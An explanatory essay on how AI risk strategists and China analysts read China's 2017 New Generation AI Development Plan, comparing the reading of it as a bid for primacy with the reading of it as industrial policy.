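# How AI risk strategists read China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

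## The plan of July 2017 and its first readers

In the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set goals for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The goal for 2030 was for China to reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications. English-language writers often call the document the AIDP, and some early articles call it the "Next Generation" plan.

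Readers abroad have understood the plan as a bid for primacy in AI, as industrial policy, as the start of a drive for artificial general intelligence, or as grounds for cooperation on safety. They included AI risk strategists, the researchers and funders who study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what policy would prevent it. The choice of reading matters to them because a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to hurry, and hurrying tends to reduce safety work.

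Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Nobody had built it by 2017. The successful systems of that year were narrow, so a program that recognised faces could not translate a letter or play a board game. A country can want to lead the world in narrow AI without having an AGI project.

Industrial policy is state support for building up chosen industries through targets, subsidies, government purchases and research funds. China had practised it for years, with uneven results. Mcdonald (2017), in *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*, an Associated Press report, described a 2009 plan for China to sell five million electric cars a year by 2020. Generous subsidies made China the largest market for such cars by 2016, but sales that year were little more than 300,000. A broader 2015 programme, "Made in China 2025", aimed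 to produce high-tech components and materials domestically in ten industries.

### The setting

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the best human player in the world. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that these defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions, according to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*. CNAS (2017), an article on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared AlphaGo to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The article relies on the same two unnamed professors, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

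Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, described the plan's origins at a press briefing on 21 July 2017 (transcript in China's State Council Information Office, 2017). In July 2016, he said, Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies had proposed a major state research programme in AI, and the central leadership quickly took up the idea. Their proposal came four months after the match against Lee and ten months before the match against Ke. The second defeat may have added urgency, but the plan was already under way.

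The Obama White House published three reports on AI in late 2016. Two came out in October, one on the policy questions that AI raised and the other setting out a strategy for federal research. The third, on automation and the economy, followed in December. All three came after the academicians' proposal but in time for the Chinese drafters to read them. The drafters wrote in the plan's opening pages that the major developed countries were treating AI as a "major strategy" for competitiveness and national security. The quotation is from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the most cited English version. DigiChina began at the think tank New America and is now based at Stanford University.

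China had already issued a three-year programme for AI in May 2016, under its "Internet+" campaign to spread the internet through the economy. The text, available in English as CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, is mostly about products such as smart homes, self-driving cars, drones, wearable devices and robots. It ran only to 2018, while the 2017 plan ran to 2030 and put basic research first among its tasks. The Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning body) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the 2017 plan with the help of several hundred experts.

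### How such a plan takes effect

The State Council issued the plan as Document No. 35 of 2017, with a covering notice that asked every ministry and provincial-level government to "carefully implement" it. The notice appears at the start of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), a second English version, from the Foundation for Law and International Affairs. A document of this kind sets a direction for the rest of the state but is not a law. This one has no budget of its own. In the section on resources, the State Council told officials to make full use of existing funds and facilities and to attract private capital. Within a day of the release, Mcdonald noted that the announcement gave no details of financial commitments.

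Ministries and provinces then write their own plans. On 4 December, Zhejiang, a province on the east coast, issued its plan for 2017 to 2022, the *浙江省新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), whose title is the national plan's with the province's name in front. In the same month the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan with much more specific technical targets than the State Council's. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96 per cent by 2020, and medical imaging systems were to detect more than 95 per cent of certain common diseases. The Ministry of Education wrote a plan for universities, which opens by stating that its purpose is to implement Document No. 35 (CSET, *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*).

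Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, argued in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) that mayors and provincial governors act on the plan because doing so can help them win promotion. The State Council gives local officials a long list of things it would like to see, and ambitious officials choose what suits their district and support it with subsidies, public contracts or demonstration projects. One development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into a venture fund for AI. The link between AI projects and promotion is plausible, but it is Sheehan's inference, since, as he noted, the criteria by which the Communist Party judges its officials are not public.

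Much of the financing system existed before the plan. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, traced government venture capital funds back to 2005 and counted an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018. In their account, the plan directed the existing funds towards AI and created no new means of finance.

### Six parts and three steps

The text has six parts. Part I assesses China's position, and Part II sets out the principles and targets. Part III, by far the longest, lists tasks. Parts IV to VI cover resources, supporting measures such as laws and standards, and the organisation of the work.

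The State Council divided its goals into three steps and gave the industrial targets in renminbi (RMB), the Chinese currency.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | In step with globally advanced levels | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Theory, technology and applications world-leading |
| Core AI industry | Above 150 billion RMB | Above 400 billion RMB | Above 1 trillion RMB |
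| Related industries | Above 1 trillion RMB | Above 5 trillion RMB | Above 10 trillion RMB |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations, in some areas | First AI laws; ability to assess AI security | More complete laws, norms and policies |

At July 2017 exchange rates, Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017) put the core industry targets for the first two steps at about $22 billion and $59 billion, and the State Council's English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), put the 2030 target at about $148 billion. The core industry was to grow almost sevenfold in the ten years after 2020. These figures are less exact than they look because the State Council did not define where the core industry ends and the related industries begin.

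English-language accounts sometimes got even the plan's dates wrong. Reuters gave 2025 as the year China meant to become a world leader, five years earlier than the plan did. Translators also disagree about how strong a claim the third step makes about China's place among the world's centres of AI innovation.

### What the plan contains

The drafters wrote that China ranked second in the world in the number of its scientific papers and patents on AI, led in speech and image recognition, and had a great deal of data and a very large home market. But they also wrote that it lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as high-end chips, key equipment, software and materials. They added that its research institutes and companies did not yet have international influence, and that it had far fewer first-rate specialists than it needed.

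Research comes first among the tasks of Part III. The State Council named eight fields of basic theory:

- big-data intelligence
- sensing and computing across several media, such as sound and images
- hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work together
- swarm intelligence, in which many participants solve a problem jointly
- the coordination and control of autonomous systems
- advanced machine learning
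- brain-inspired intelligence, which models computing on the brain
- quantum computing for AI

A similar list of applied technologies runs from chips to language processing. To staff this work, the plan called for universities to set up AI departments and admit more graduate students, and for recruiters to bring in leading scientists from abroad.

The industrial tasks cover robots, self-driving vehicles, drones and virtual reality, and the use of AI in older industries such as farming, logistics and finance. Officials were to create industrial parks and help leading companies become global brands. In public services, the State Council wanted AI in classrooms, hospitals, elder care, courts, traffic control and pollution monitoring. The same chapter has a section on public security that covers video analysis, biometric identification and early-warning systems for the police.

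A shorter section concerns military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military work. It calls for universities, companies and the arms industry to set up regular channels of communication. It also calls for using AI in military command and defence equipment, and defence technology in civilian work. Part III also has a section on infrastructure, chiefly 5G networks, databases and supercomputers.

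The last task is a research programme called "1 + N". The "1" is a new national mega-project for basic theory and widely usable technologies. The "N" stands for research programmes the state was already running or planning in areas such as chips, brain science, quantum computing and robotics. These were now to include more work on AI. The National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, was to support more work on AI across disciplines.

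Part V covers tax relief for small companies, technical standards, patent pools, retraining for workers and AI courses in schools, as well as law, ethics, safety supervision and international cooperation.

The State Council put the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) in charge of carrying out the plan. A new office inside MOST was to do the daily work, and a new committee of experts was to advise on strategy. A "leading small group" for science and technology reform, one of the bodies through which China's top leaders coordinate ministries, stood above them. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster described MOST as a waning ministry that had driven the plan and could use it to stay relevant.

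### Translators, China analysts and AI risk strategists

Triolo, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Webster, of Yale Law School, belonged to the first group of foreign readers, the translators. With Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre and Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, they published the full text in English on 1 August 2017, twelve days after its release. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* counts this among the project's first major translations. Readers without Chinese, including most people who worked on AI risk, knew the plan through these four translators' wording.

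China analysts study the country's politics, economy or armed forces for a living. They overlap with the translators, since the DigiChina group published a commentary on the same day as its translation. Its contributors disagreed about what to emphasize. Creemers placed the plan in the context of how China usually plans its development, while Kania focused on its military uses and the possibility that China might overtake the United States. Sheehan was also a China analyst.

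AI risk strategists had other questions about the plan. Jeffrey Ding worked on both China and AI risk. He studied Chinese AI at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on large-scale risks, and wrote a long report on China's strategy, which getAbstract's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* summarises. Most of his colleagues in AI risk had no training in the study of China.

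Until then, AI risk strategists had mostly pictured races between development teams. In a well-known 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the same powerful system, and each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The mathematics was the same whether a team was a company, a university laboratory or a government programme.

One of their early responses was a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI risk write. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (fortyeridania, 2017), posted on 10 August 2017, linked to the DigiChina commentary and drew five comments. In the longest, the forum member Wei Dai retranslated the clause on safety supervision because he thought the published English had obscured its meaning. Most of the others concerned the meaning of one odd phrase about robots. Nobody in the thread mentioned a race with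 China.

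## The reading that Beijing was bidding for primacy

Elsa Kania, one of the plan's four translators, made the most detailed early case that it announced a contest between states. In an August 2017 DigiChina commentary by Creemers and colleagues, she wrote that China's leaders saw AI as a core part of international competition and that China might overtake the United States. She added that the plan's talk of innovation might remain an aspiration if the plan were only rhetoric, but she took it seriously because she saw an extensive research agenda backed by sustained attention and "significant funding".

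As part of that agenda, the State Council wanted Chinese companies to buy foreign firms, invest in start-ups and open laboratories overseas. Kania expected this to cause friction in Washington, where politicians were already debating whether the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, should look harder at Chinese investment in AI. She also noted the plan's heavy emphasis on brain-inspired AI, quantum-accelerated machine learning and other work that could change the whole field. A country that trails in current methods has the most to gain from such a change, because its rivals' lead would lose much of its value. She expected the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to draw on civilian advances through military-civil fusion, though she warned that transferring breakthroughs between civilian and military use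 would not always be easy.

Kania made much the same case in a *Diplomat* article that the English edition of the Chinese magazine 中国经贸聚焦 reprinted as *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017). She picked out the phrase "first-mover advantage" from the plan's opening paragraph, and thought the armed forces would probably use several technologies on the research list, including swarm intelligence, automated decision-making and unmanned systems. She did not claim that the plan was a military document, and the article also covers slowing growth, health care, the courts and censorship.

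This view of the military side is older than the plan. *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, published in the online journal The Strategy Bridge in June 2017, already described dominance in emerging technologies as "highly contested" between the two countries. When the plan came out a month later, people who held this view could quote it as an official text.

### The argument and its premises

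Put as a chain of claims, the argument runs as follows:

1. China's government regards AI as a field in which states compete.
2. It regards AI as a matter of national security.
3. When the central government sets a goal of this kind, provinces and companies mobilise behind it.
4. The country that leads in AI gains military and economic power.
5. China's rivals therefore have to respond.

The claim about competition comes from the plan itself. In DigiChina's translation, a paragraph of Part I opens by calling AI "a new focus of international competition", and the drafters then urged China to seize the initiative. But they were describing what the major developed countries had already begun to do, and they did not name the United States there or in the targets of Part II. The paragraph is one of eight in their assessment. In others they presented AI as a source of growth, a help with an ageing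 population, and a cause of problems with jobs and privacy.

The text also links AI to national security. The drafters cited security as a reason for raising AI to a national strategy, and they listed defence among the uses of AI for both 2025 and 2030. National security comes last in the list of things AI was to support, after science and technology, the economy and social development. That order proves little, but nothing in these passages makes security the overriding purpose.

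Readers judged whether provinces and companies would mobilise from China's earlier plans and from what they saw happen next. In February 2018, Kania reported in *The Diplomat*'s *China's AI Agenda Advances* that at least fifteen government bodies, including three military ones, were helping to carry out the plan, and that as many as 19 cities and provinces were working on AI policies. Beijing was planning an AI park for up to 400 companies at a cost of 13.8 billion RMB (about $2.1 billion).

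Kania also found that companies had been pushing the state. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had proposed a state-funded "China Brain" programme in 2015 and had said he would welcome military money for it. The 2017 plan resembled his proposal. Kania thought the first impulse for a national strategy might well have come from the private sector, which does not fit easily with the view that Beijing gives orders and companies follow them.

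The money was still largely expected. In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, published in Foreign Policy in September 2017, Kania and Gregory Allen, a specialist in AI and national security, inferred from China's semiconductor funding that large increases for AI would follow. The Chinese government had announced a semiconductor fund of 1 trillion RMB (about $150 billion) in 2014 and had made a third of it available by 2017. Their inference was reasonable, but the AI plan, unlike the semiconductor fund, did not include a figure.

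The State Council wrote little about how leadership in AI would turn into power over other countries. Kania used other Chinese sources to fill this gap. She opened the introduction to *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), with the plan's sentence on international competition, then turned to military writers. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, expected AI to bring "a profound military revolution". AlphaGo's victories at Go had strongly impressed PLA strategists, who took them as a sign that a machine might one day help plan a campaign. Some foresaw a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. Kania thought China might have an advantage here, because its universities, companies and armed forces were closer to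 one another than their American counterparts.

In the same report, she cautioned that the PLA did not seem to have a formal strategy for AI and that its thinking was at an early stage. She added that machine learning needs a great deal of data, and an army can seldom collect enough about its own operations, let alone an enemy's. She called her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative". The argument that leadership in AI would bring power therefore depended on what Chinese officers expected, and at that time neither they nor anyone else had much experience of AI in war.

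The claim that other countries must respond is a judgement about their interests, which no Chinese document could establish. It also leaves open how they should respond. Kania, who gave the fullest statement of the rivalry reading, recommended more American funding for basic research, more scholarships and closer links between the Pentagon and technology companies. She favoured targeted limits on Chinese investment and on the transfer of hardware such as machine-learning chips, but doubted that anyone could stop knowledge from spreading. She also wanted the Pentagon to consider supporting unofficial talks with China on military AI, because competition could lead to "destabilizing arms race dynamics".

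### From the plan to US security policy

Allen and Kania's *Foreign Policy* article was aimed at Washington as much as at Beijing. They described the Chinese plan as strikingly similar to the Obama administration's 2016 reports, down to many specific recommendations. The Trump administration, by contrast, had proposed to cut AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 per cent, to $175 million, and had left more than 70 of about 100 posts in the White House science office empty. They argued that China was carrying out a good American policy that America had dropped. They thought the copying could even be beneficial if it led to a better understanding of AI's risks.

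Eric Schmidt brought the plan to a larger audience. He was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. At a CNAS conference on 1 November 2017, he told officials and researchers that he had read the plan and found it "pretty simple" (transcript in CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). He said the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be better than the Americans by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

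This reading is simpler and more aggressive than the plan itself. The State Council's goal for 2025 covered only some technologies and applications, and China could meet the goal for 2030 without dominating the industry.

Later in the same session, Schmidt gave a milder forecast than the Chinese goals he had reported. He assumed that the American lead would continue for five years and that the two countries might then be at about the same level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then, so he did not expect it to meet those goals on schedule.

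Much of the press coverage lost this distinction. The headline of Patrick Tucker's report on the speech for the news site Defense One, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented a Chinese target as Schmidt's prediction. The Washington Examiner's *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence* reported that the Chinese government's goals included overtaking the United States as early as 2020, when the State Council had planned only to draw level. The NZ Herald did quote Schmidt's milder forecast, but presented his speech and Kania's report as two similar warnings.

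A State Department official in the audience asked Schmidt how to prevent an AI arms race. Schmidt replied that China's progress concerned him but did not have to mean an arms race. He thought the government should start by replacing its outdated and insecure computer systems. He also proposed a national strategy, more research funding and easier immigration for scientists, including Iranians. He opposed early regulation and doubted that export limits would work well, since the mathematics was widely known and AI has no equivalent of the fissile material that states can control.

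In December Allen built on the speech in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He called China's military and commercial ambitions in AI the first credible threat to American technological supremacy since the Soviet Union, and wrote that Chinese dominance was likely unless American policy changed massively. He also wrote that China had said it would lead the world by 2025, an error Reuters had made in July. The State Council's target was 2030, so the error made the threat look five years closer.

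These warnings came from a small circle. Allen and Kania were both adjunct fellows at CNAS. Paul Scharre, who ran its technology programme, interviewed Schmidt on stage, helped to edit Kania's report and wrote its preface. Allen helped to prepare the transcript of Schmidt's speech. They may all have been right, but *Foreign Policy*, Schmidt's speech and *Battlefield Singularity* did not offer three independent assessments. In a news report on Kania's findings, *World power threatened by Chinese AI*, however, one expert suggested that the claims might be "sabre-rattling".

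Chinese leaders helped make the argument credible. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that President Xi Jinping repeated the plan's themes in his speech to the Communist Party congress in October 2017, and that official enthusiasm for military-civil fusion added to American unease. Xi's public support made it harder to dismiss the plan as one ministry's wish list.

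American military writers came to treat overtaking the United States as China's declared aim. Major Richard Uber of the US Air Force called it a "stated national goal" in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a National Intelligence University monograph that uses information up to the end of 2020. The 2017 plan's passages on competition and targets contain no such statement, though its goal for 2030 comes close to implying it, since the United States was ahead in 2017. Uber presented President Trump's 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI as a direct challenge to the Chinese goal.

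American strategists were also changing their view of the world as a whole, and an order of this kind might well have come without any plan from Beijing. Uber noted that the phrase "great power competition" appeared once in passing in the 2017 US National Security Strategy and was a prominent theme of the National Military Strategy a year later. He thought China's AI strategy was "hyper-focused" on economics.

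By 2020 Schmidt was chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it and the president. Uber cites his summary of the commissioners' opinion that the United States needed a leading position in emerging technology for both its economy and its security. In Vanian (2020), *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, a report for *Fortune*, Schmidt described possible Chinese leadership in AI as a security threat that would become real if the United States did not spend billions of dollars more on research. This argument hardly depends on the text of the plan. It starts from the value of AI leadership to a country, and the Chinese target adds urgency.

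Military readers who wanted the text got the DigiChina version, which the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished under the heading *In Their Own Words*. Republishing a translation does not endorse any reading of it, but an officer who looked up the plan on the institute's website could also find a summary of Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, the best-known statement of the rivalry reading.

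The idea of a race later became official language when the second Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the idea that either country can achieve true dominance. Some of those who promoted the race also had a financial interest in it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI told a congressional subcommittee that the country quickest to bring AI into warfare "wins", and his company obtained a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. His interest does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from people without contracts.

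### Catching up or getting ahead

The passages that support the rivalry reading also fit a government that fears falling behind. The drafters wrote that other countries had moved first, admitted to large gaps at home and aimed only to catch up by 2020. Allen and Kania's comparison with the Obama reports also weakens the case for the rivalry reading, because similarities between the two countries' documents cannot show that China wanted something the United States did not.

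Kania found the same fear in the PLA. It had been slow to adopt information technology, which had given American forces a great advantage. Its officers worried about another "generational gap" and even spoke of a "technological surprise attack". François Godement similarly observed in *The China dream goes digital*, which he wrote with Stanzel and colleagues, that catching up with the United States was still the priority in the Chinese writing on AI that Kania had examined for that volume.

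Strategists who read the plan as a bid for primacy reply that a government can start out of fear and still intend to finish ahead. The State Council wrote of a first-mover advantage and of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", which both imply leading other countries rather than matching them. Allen developed this argument in *Understanding China’s AI Strategy* (2019), after four trips to China in the second half of 2018. He reported that Xi had used similar language that October, when he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should hold the high ground in core AI technologies. Allen identified world leadership in AI and less dependence on foreign technology as two aims of the plan and of "Made in China 2025". A Tsinghua University study that he cited already described a race of "two giants".

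Allen also met Chinese officials who worried about an AI arms race. He did not conclude that they were insincere, because states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He was more suspicious of a paper China submitted to the United Nations in April 2018, which supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have had no practical effect. That definition matters more to a foreign defence ministry than China's motives do, because the ministry has to plan for the weapons China builds regardless of why it builds them.

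At one point Allen claimed more than the plan's text supports. He wrote that the plan identifies AI as a "historic opportunity" for national security leapfrogging, meaning skipping a stage of technology to overtake a rival. In DigiChina's translation, the sentence containing that phrase is about the development of AI in general. It mentions economic and social development first, then support for national security, and it links the leap to the nation's overall competitiveness. Allen had better evidence for military leapfrogging in speeches by Chinese defence executives, one of whom said plainly that AI would bring it about.

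Allen was also much less alarmed in his 2019 report than in his 2017 article. He wrote that prevailing American commentary differed greatly from what he now believed to be the facts. By the Tsinghua study's count, China had 977 top AI specialists and the United States had 5,518. None of the most popular machine learning frameworks came from China, and Chinese companies depended on foreign chips. Allen still thought that China had largely earned its place as one of the two leading countries in AI, but Chinese leaders themselves acknowledged obstacles to the dominance he had called likely in 2017.

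China's motive matters in choosing a response. In 2018 an American export ban nearly bankrupted the Chinese electronics company ZTE. Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then told China's legislators that the country should learn its lesson and stop relying on imported chips and basic software. Allen noted that self-reliance was an old aim that had become more urgent. The Chinese government had shown signs of both wanting to get ahead and fearing dependence. Export limits may slow its attempt to get ahead, but they also confirm that fear.

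The plan's text shows that the State Council wanted China to lead the world in AI and saw a connection between AI and national security, as the rivalry reading holds. The stronger claim that Beijing declared a bid to dominate the United States depends on military writings, precedents such as the semiconductor fund, and Schmidt's paraphrase.

### Kania's later caution

Kania's later work makes the phrase "arms race" harder to defend, because it casts doubt on how much anyone knew about the Chinese side. In a February 2018 *Diplomat* article, she complained that accounts of China's rise in AI were "often hyped and sensationalized". She listed risks, including a shortage of skilled people, an investment bubble and wasteful state support, and pointed to the poor results of earlier heavy spending to build a semiconductor industry.

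In May of that year, she wrote in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (2018) that a deeper fusion of China's defence and commercial sectors faced considerable challenges. That fusion had been her main reason for thinking that the PLA might benefit more from AI than the US military. She still thought that success could allow China to pioneer new forms of military power.

Two years later, her Brookings Institution paper *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) reported heavy Chinese investment in robotics and swarming. But she put "AI weapons" in quotation marks, and she found it difficult to judge how sophisticated the systems were. Those that Chinese sources described as autonomous or "intelligentized" had so far built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles.

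## The reading that it was industrial policy

Rogier Creemers, who translated the plan with Kania and two others, thought it looked much like earlier Chinese plans. In the August 2017 commentary he wrote with colleagues, he titled his opening section "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning".

Chinese policymaking, he explained, starts from a "dominant contradiction", the basic tension of a historical period. In 2017 this was between the nation's high material needs and its lagging productivity. Officials derive a set of problems from it, and smaller problems from those, and must solve them all before the country can move to its next stage. Since Deng Xiaoping came to power in the late 1970s, the leadership had looked to science and technology for much of the solution. AI was therefore a new tool for problems China already had, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country,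 traffic in the big cities and unaccountable civil servants.

Creemers compared the State Council's plan to "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives", whereas the American Moon programme had one simple aim. He found little in the plan about how to reach its objectives except by spending money. He also thought that the drafters had included several sections, phrases and terms only to soothe parts of a bureaucracy that works by consensus. If so, a foreign reader who takes every phrase as a statement of intent will misread some of them. Creemers did not identify the phrases, so his point is hard to apply to any particular line.

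His precedent was "informatization", China's long drive to bring government and the economy online, which also had mixed objectives. Internet use spread and some companies became hugely successful, but officials had neglected security and compatibility, and the country was still dealing with the consequences.

Creemers wrote that drafting such a plan takes "real political capital", and he expected considerable resources to go into carrying it out. He thought it equally wrong to dismiss the plan as paperwork or to see it merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination".

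China's economic situation at the time supports him. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), the plan and "Made in China 2025" were both part of a broader strategy to find new sources of growth, when the government's growth targets were still around 6.5 per cent a year. But the leadership also hoped, by Carnegie's account, that state-directed development would help close the technological gap with the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing's AI Strategy*, published a month after the plan, likewise combined economic planning with rivalry, describing in one sentence both "old-school centrally guided economic development" and an opening salvo in a global race to dominate AI.

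### Ministries and companies

In their part of the DigiChina commentary, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster wrote that the drafters had tied AI to almost every major state science programme, which suited the science ministry, MOST. But they doubted that ministry planners or government scientists would lead the work, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They wrote that Chinese companies would probably be among the world leaders in several kinds of AI application by 2030, but that a government plan might not be the reason.

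Strategists who held this reading also questioned what it would mean for one country to lead in AI. A company with the best Chinese-language software cannot necessarily sell it in other languages, and self-driving cars need detailed maps that someone owns. A country could therefore be far ahead in one application while having only a small role in another.

Triolo took this further in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), written with Jimmy Goodrich of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body. They argued that the Chinese government was riding a wave that private companies had started. In November 2017 MOST named four companies as an AI "national team". Baidu was to lead in self-driving cars, Alibaba in smart cities, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in voice recognition. Each company was already working in its assigned field, and Triolo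 and Goodrich suspected that officials wanted to take the credit.

In 2018 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, chose 14 AI projects to support, and the list gives a similar impression. It included drones from DJI and Alibaba's City Brain, a system for managing traffic and other city services. Alibaba would almost certainly have paid for its project without state support, and most of the other companies seemed to have plenty of venture capital. Triolo and Goodrich expected public purchasing to matter more, once cities began to buy such systems in earnest. They also noted that similar national efforts on the "internet of things" in 2008 and "big data" in 2013 appeared to have petered out.

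Still, they called China's government initiatives the most ambitious and best funded of any country that had made AI a priority. By the end of 2017 MOST was running an office to carry out the plan, with 15 other agencies taking part, and had appointed a committee of 27 advisers. Most were engineers and computer scientists, but the committee also had an immunologist, a city planner and an expert on farming. Five came from technology companies and at least three from the armed forces or defence electronics. This is roughly the committee one would expect for a plan about the whole economy. But three PLA organisations had places in the office, so the effort was not purely civilian.

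State investment in chips fits the industrial reading better than the rivalry reading. Companies mostly train AI systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), and China had no serious competitor to the foreign makers. It was about ten years behind in reprogrammable chips, which are also useful for AI. Yet the largest investments, more than $40 billion, were going into memory chips and chip factories, which are comparatively mature technologies. The national chip fund had backed only one GPU company, whose chips for the PLA were at least ten years out of date. A government hurrying to win an AI race would probably have spent the money differently. MOST did commission research on new kinds of AI chip, but Triolo and Goodrich thought these were a long way from commercial use.

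### From Beijing to the town hall

Matt Sheehan accepted Creemers's description of the plan as a wish list but thought Creemers had underestimated how much a wish list can do. In his February 2018 MacroPolo article, he contrasted the plan with China's high-speed railways. Over about ten years, the central government spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track, which was more track than the rest of the world had built. Central officials designed that network, and state-owned companies mostly built it. Officials in Beijing could not design AI development in the same way, because AI has hundreds of uses across industries and private companies do most of the work.

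The process Sheehan described starts with a signal. In the English translation of the plan, he counted 530 words on strategic objectives and 6,704 on tasks. Foreign readers concentrated on the objectives, which are too abstract to guide a mayor. But according to another MacroPolo page on the plan, the objectives did signal that officials who promoted AI in their area would be rewarded.

The plan's tasks range from maritime robots to parcel sorting and "smart fisheries", and the central government lets local officials choose which to pursue. It hopes that enough local projects will together make China a leader in AI.

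The officials' choices varied widely. In Sheehan's examples, a branch of the Beijing police paid 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) for software to track people through security cameras. A middling engineering university in Shandong opened the province's first research centre for medical and marine AI. The Nanjing development zone that set up a large AI venture fund also offered each company that moved there 5 million yuan ($794,000) for research.

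These projects create customers for AI companies and produce data for training their systems. New companies then appear, and more money goes into research. The projects affect China's overall position in AI much less directly than another mile of track extends a railway, but they all help to strengthen it.

Sheehan expected waste and corruption, probably tens of billions of dollars' worth. He thought officials at both levels had accepted this because they expected far larger gains in the long run. The consulting firm PwC had forecast that AI would add $7 trillion to China's economy by 2030. Sheehan found such estimates vague, but they gave a rough idea of the gains officials had in mind.

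He did not claim that everything worked through mayors, and work on chips and military uses was more centralised. He also thought the system suited the plan's economic goals better than its scientific ones, since subsidies and contracts can speed up the spread of a technology that already works but cannot be relied on to produce a discovery. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, came from a few researchers in a neglected area of the field. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, had left the United States for Canada partly in protest at military funding of AI research.

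Sheehan's argument is weakest on cause and effect. His examples show local governments spending on AI, but some of those governments had started before the State Council asked them to. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out.

The Chinese government has used the same method since. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, a set of opinions on spreading AI through the economy and public services. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here*, ranked it below the 2017 plan in importance but expected a similar series of documents to follow, and one on energy had already appeared. He listed the poor finances of local governments among the reasons for doubt about the policy, since local officials need money to act on Beijing's goals. In DigiChina's *Forum* on China's 15th Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium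 China wrote that Beijing was moving to stop local officials from wasting capital on ill-considered data centres.

### Ding and the earlier plans

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, placed the plan in a longer history. Ding wanted to correct several common beliefs about Chinese AI, including that the 2017 plan started China's AI planning and that the whole effort was run from the top. He pointed out that AI had become one of the state's science "megaprojects" in February 2017, five months before the plan.

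These megaprojects were modelled on a science and technology plan that the State Council issued in 2006. That plan ran to 2020, had an estimated 500 billion RMB ($75 billion) for research and set up 16 megaprojects, including chip manufacturing and large nuclear reactors. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers took part in drafting it. As the ministries pushed the plan towards megaprojects, scientists objected to how much control bureaucrats would have over research. In 2004 a group of prominent Chinese scientists, some working abroad, criticised the draft in a special issue of *Nature*.

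Ding saw signs of similar infighting over AI. The May 2016 programme had made four agencies responsible for the AI industry. The 2017 plan gave MOST the office that would carry it out and, by his account, did not mention the other three. Five months later, one of those three, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published its own action plan. This is weak evidence of infighting at best, because the NDRC, another of the three, had helped draft the 2017 plan.

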